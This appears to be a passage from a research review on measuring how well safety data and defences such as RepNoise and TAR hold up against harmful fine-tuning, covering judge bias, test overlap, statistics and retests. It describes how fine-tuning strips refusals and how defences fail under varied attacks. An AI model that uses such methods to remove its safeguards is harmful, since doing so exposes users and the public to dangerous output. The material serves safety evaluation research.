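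Overlap between the safety data and the test prompts can make a model look safer than it is. A model that refuses questions like those in BeaverTails may still comply with harmful instructions, as Bianchi and colleagues found. But the harmful examples in the simulated attack also resemble the test prompts, which makes the attack more effective on them. The harmful rate measured after fine-tuning could therefore be too high or too low.

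When two selection methods are compared on the same test, the overlap matters only if it favours one of them. It could favour Pharmacist over random selection, because Pharmacist ranks the safety examples using 200 validation prompts that probably also come from BeaverTails.

A different problem arises when the judge learned from the same labels as the model. If annotators often marked a certain kind of harmful answer as safe, the model can learn to give that kind of answer, and the judge will mark it as safe too. Suppose two models each answer half of the test prompts harmfully. The judge never flags a safe answer, but it catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and only 80% of the second's. The measured rates of harmful answers are 45% and 40%, so the second model appears 5 points safer although the two are equally harmful.

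Individual verdicts can be debatable. In one example printed by Liu and colleagues, a teacher asks how to approach a student for a date. The judge passed the answer from the model trained on Pharmacist's selection, which calls a date inappropriate but then suggests joining the student's club to get to know them better. It flagged the answer from the model trained on random examples, which advises keeping professional boundaries and talking to the school but leaves open whether a relationship could be appropriate. The flagged answer also starts by repeating the teacher's question, which may have influenced the judge. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a gain of three or four points on 1,000 prompts is only 30 or 40 verdicts.

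### Other prompts and other judges

Hsiung and colleagues avoided part of the circularity by taking their safety prompts from BeaverTails but testing on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions from the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. They kept the BeaverTails judge and relied on earlier reports that it agrees with human labels. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard as a second judge, but only for models before later fine-tuning.

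Harmful fine-tuning can also make a model unsafe when the data comes from a source other than BeaverTails. Tian and colleagues trained a code model on general harmful instructions from another source, and it complied with 92% to 98% of the requests in three sets of harmful prompts about code.

Smaller differences between defences may depend more on which safety test is used. Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with three other tests, one of them from the 2023 study. When tampering raised a model's StrongREJECT score, its other scores tended to rise too, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.71. The four tests evidently detect much of the same damage, but two defences with similar scores on one test could easily rank in the opposite order on another.

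A judge also has to read the whole response. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen code model on harmful data and sent it 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases, the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content anyway. This happened even in 22 of the 32 cases where the model assigned a probability above 0.9 to opening with a refusal. A test that checks only for phrases such as "I cannot" would count these responses as safe.

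### Retests of published defences

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested two defences, RepNoise and TAR. The RepNoise paper had reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper had tested 28 attacks and claimed resistance to up to 5,000 training steps.

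The original RepNoise test fed the model the harmful examples in a fixed order and generated the model's answers without randomness, so repeating the test would have given the same result. Qi and colleagues used the same released model, data and judge, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. Different random orders were enough to make RepNoise fail, and TAR failed in the same way.

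Qi and colleagues also reached different conclusions when they made other small changes: using different training software for the same attack, adjusting the fine-tuning settings, or changing the format of the test prompts. They also found side effects that the original evaluations could miss.

Passing a single test is particularly weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker, because the attacker can keep trying. If a defence survives an attack in 80% of runs, one test will probably make it look sound, but an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting past it at least once.

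How to combine several runs depends on the threat. The average harmful rate suits a developer worried about customers weakening safety by accident, but the worst run matters more for deliberate attacks. Qi and colleagues recommend limiting each claim to a stated type of attacker, much as one rating for physical safes covers an expert with common burglary tools and 15 minutes.

Claims about better safety data need the same kind of retest as RepNoise and TAR, which change the training algorithm. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and others, which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them.

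The retests also give reason to interpret knowledge tests carefully. Qi and colleagues found that accuracy on WMDP can be unrelated to whether a model has lost a kind of dangerous knowledge. They studied models that had learned the knowledge before developers tried to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were never trained on most of it, so the finding applies less directly to them.

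### Benchmarks of resistance to tampering

TamperBench searches over training settings, which makes it harder for a defence to pass by luck. But without the limit on how much ability a model may lose, the search can end with a badly degraded model. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on the general-knowledge benchmark, down from 59%, so it may have been of little use to an attacker even though it was willing to comply.

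A defence can look effective because it damages the model. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge benchmark from about 45% to about 18% before any tampering. Eight points of that drop came from failure to follow the required answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

StrongREJECT also scores the quality of harmful answers, so comparisons between models can be hard to interpret. Instruction-tuned Llama 3 models refused about as often as their base versions but usually ended up with higher harm scores, seemingly because they wrote better answers. Qwen3 models showed the opposite pattern. The post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version, because it refused more often and gave poorer harmful answers. Two safety datasets could also produce different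 harm scores because one leaves the model better at writing.

Mild and severe tests can also lead to different conclusions about the same defence. CRL, which trains a model to separate its internal representations of harmful and harmless material, lowered the average harm score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

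Developers of open-weight models rarely publish results of this kind. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which provides software for testing models with and without their safeguards, public disclosures do not suggest that these developers comprehensively test what their models can do with the safeguards removed.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge leaves uncertainty, because the test prompts are only a sample of the harmful requests that people could make. For a harmful rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error is

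√(p(1 − p)/n).

A rate of 40% measured on 300 prompts has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/300) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of √2 × 2.8 = 4.0 points. If one model scores 40% and the other 45%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 13 points, so the result is compatible with no difference. For the gap to be twice its standard error, each model would need about 770 prompts if the gap is 5 points, or about 2,100 if it is 3 points.

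Researchers can often get more precision from the prompts that they already have. Because both models usually answer the same ones, only the prompts on which the verdicts differ carry information about the gap. If b prompts get a harmful answer from the first model alone and c from the second alone, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose again that the gap is 5 points, or 15 prompts out of 300. With b = 30 and c = 15, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the gap is more than twice that. With b = 75 and c = 60, the standard error is 3.9 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Readers can calculate this only if a paper gives the verdict for each prompt or at least the counts b and c.

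The "up to 10.33" in the abstract of Hsiung and colleagues' paper is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect, because it is the largest of many noisy results. The paper's two main tables contain 32 gaps between the safety sets that were most and least similar to the later task. If similarity made no difference, and the gaps were independent with a standard error of 4 points each, the largest would still be about 8 points on average.

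TamperBench also reports maximums, which slightly exaggerates the damage. If 40 runs were equally harmful, the highest score would be about two standard errors above their true score by chance alone. The rises in harm scores are far too large for this to explain. The limit on lost ability is less precise, because the researchers measured ability on 560 questions. At 45% accuracy, the limit allows a drop of a tenth, or 4.5 points, and the standard error is 2.1 points.

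### Variation between training runs

Testing on more prompts does not remove the randomness of training. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because the examples arrive in a different order or the new weights start from different values. If this makes the harmful rate vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs, each tested on 300 prompts, has a standard error of √(4² + 4² + 4²) = 6.9 points. Five runs of each model would lower it to 4.7 points or less.

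Zhang and colleagues averaged their main comparison of safety targets over three runs. On 520 prompts, the 16- to 19-point advantage of explanations over stock refusals is several times the sampling error. Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise in five runs and reported the average and range. Neither Hsiung and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues reported repeated runs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Pharmacist's results varied with the step size of the simulated attack by more than the gap between Pharmacist and random selection.

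Averaging over several fine-tuning tasks or poison ratios cannot fully replace repeating the alignment stage. If a researcher aligns one model and fine-tunes copies of it in five ways, chance variation in that single alignment run affects all five results. If a method selects data at random, the researcher should also draw a new sample for each alignment run, since an unlucky sample could affect every later result.

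### Models and settings with less evidence

Much of the research on safety data uses models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hsiung and colleagues' Llama-2-13B is among the largest in comparisons of refusal data. Results on bigger models depend on the kind of later training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters for safety, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, and found that the larger models lost less of their safety. Hossain and colleagues found no such advantage under attack. In one trial, the harm score reached 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. Neither study varied the safety data, so it is uncertain whether differences between datasets shrink or grow with model size.

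Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning as the later stage. Their method, FRPO, changes the alignment stage, which would normally maximise the average reward r. FRPO instead maximises

−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)],

which gives bad answers more influence when λ is small. With λ = 0.5, a model that earns a reward of 0.9 for every answer scores 0.9. A model that earns 1 for 90% of its answers and 0 for the rest has the same average reward but scores only 0.75. The researchers report that FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safety after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their theory assumes that later training keeps the model's outputs fairly close to those of the aligned model, and an attacker need not respect that limit. Because they changed the algorithm, their results do not establish that better safety data would help in the same way.

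Evidence on reasoning models and agents is limited. STAR-1 and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* concern safety data for reasoning models, but their main results measure safety before any later fine-tuning. An agent can carry out a harmful task through steps that each look harmless, so a judge that scores single responses could miss the harm. Hsiung and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to agents, long conversations or models that process images.

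The length of later training varies widely between studies. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for 2,000 updates on 1,000 examples, while Hsiung and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning took about three minutes. O'Brien and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps, but they tested for missing knowledge, not refusals. A company adapting a model to a large collection of its own documents may train for much longer, and a small advantage after a short run could disappear by then.

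TamperBench includes harmful fine-tuning in several languages, which produced an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning on harmful data. Refusals can therefore also fail after training in other languages. This result does not establish whether English safety data protect a model that users later fine-tune and question in a language such as Hindi, or whether translated refusals would protect it better.

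The measurements also only partly cover attackers who know the safety data. Liu and colleagues' experiments come close by accident, because the safety and harmful examples share a source, but the researchers did not choose the harmful examples to counter particular refusals. An attacker may not need such knowledge. Hsiung and colleagues used the probabilities Llama-2-7B-Chat assigned to the least likely tokens in their damaging fine-tuning examples to estimate whether the model had already been trained on them. They concluded that it probably had not, yet fine-tuning on these examples still removed much of its safety.

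*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* examines three open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B and a model with safety pretraining, and argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test. People who run a model themselves can also get around its refusals by manipulating its prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than training it.
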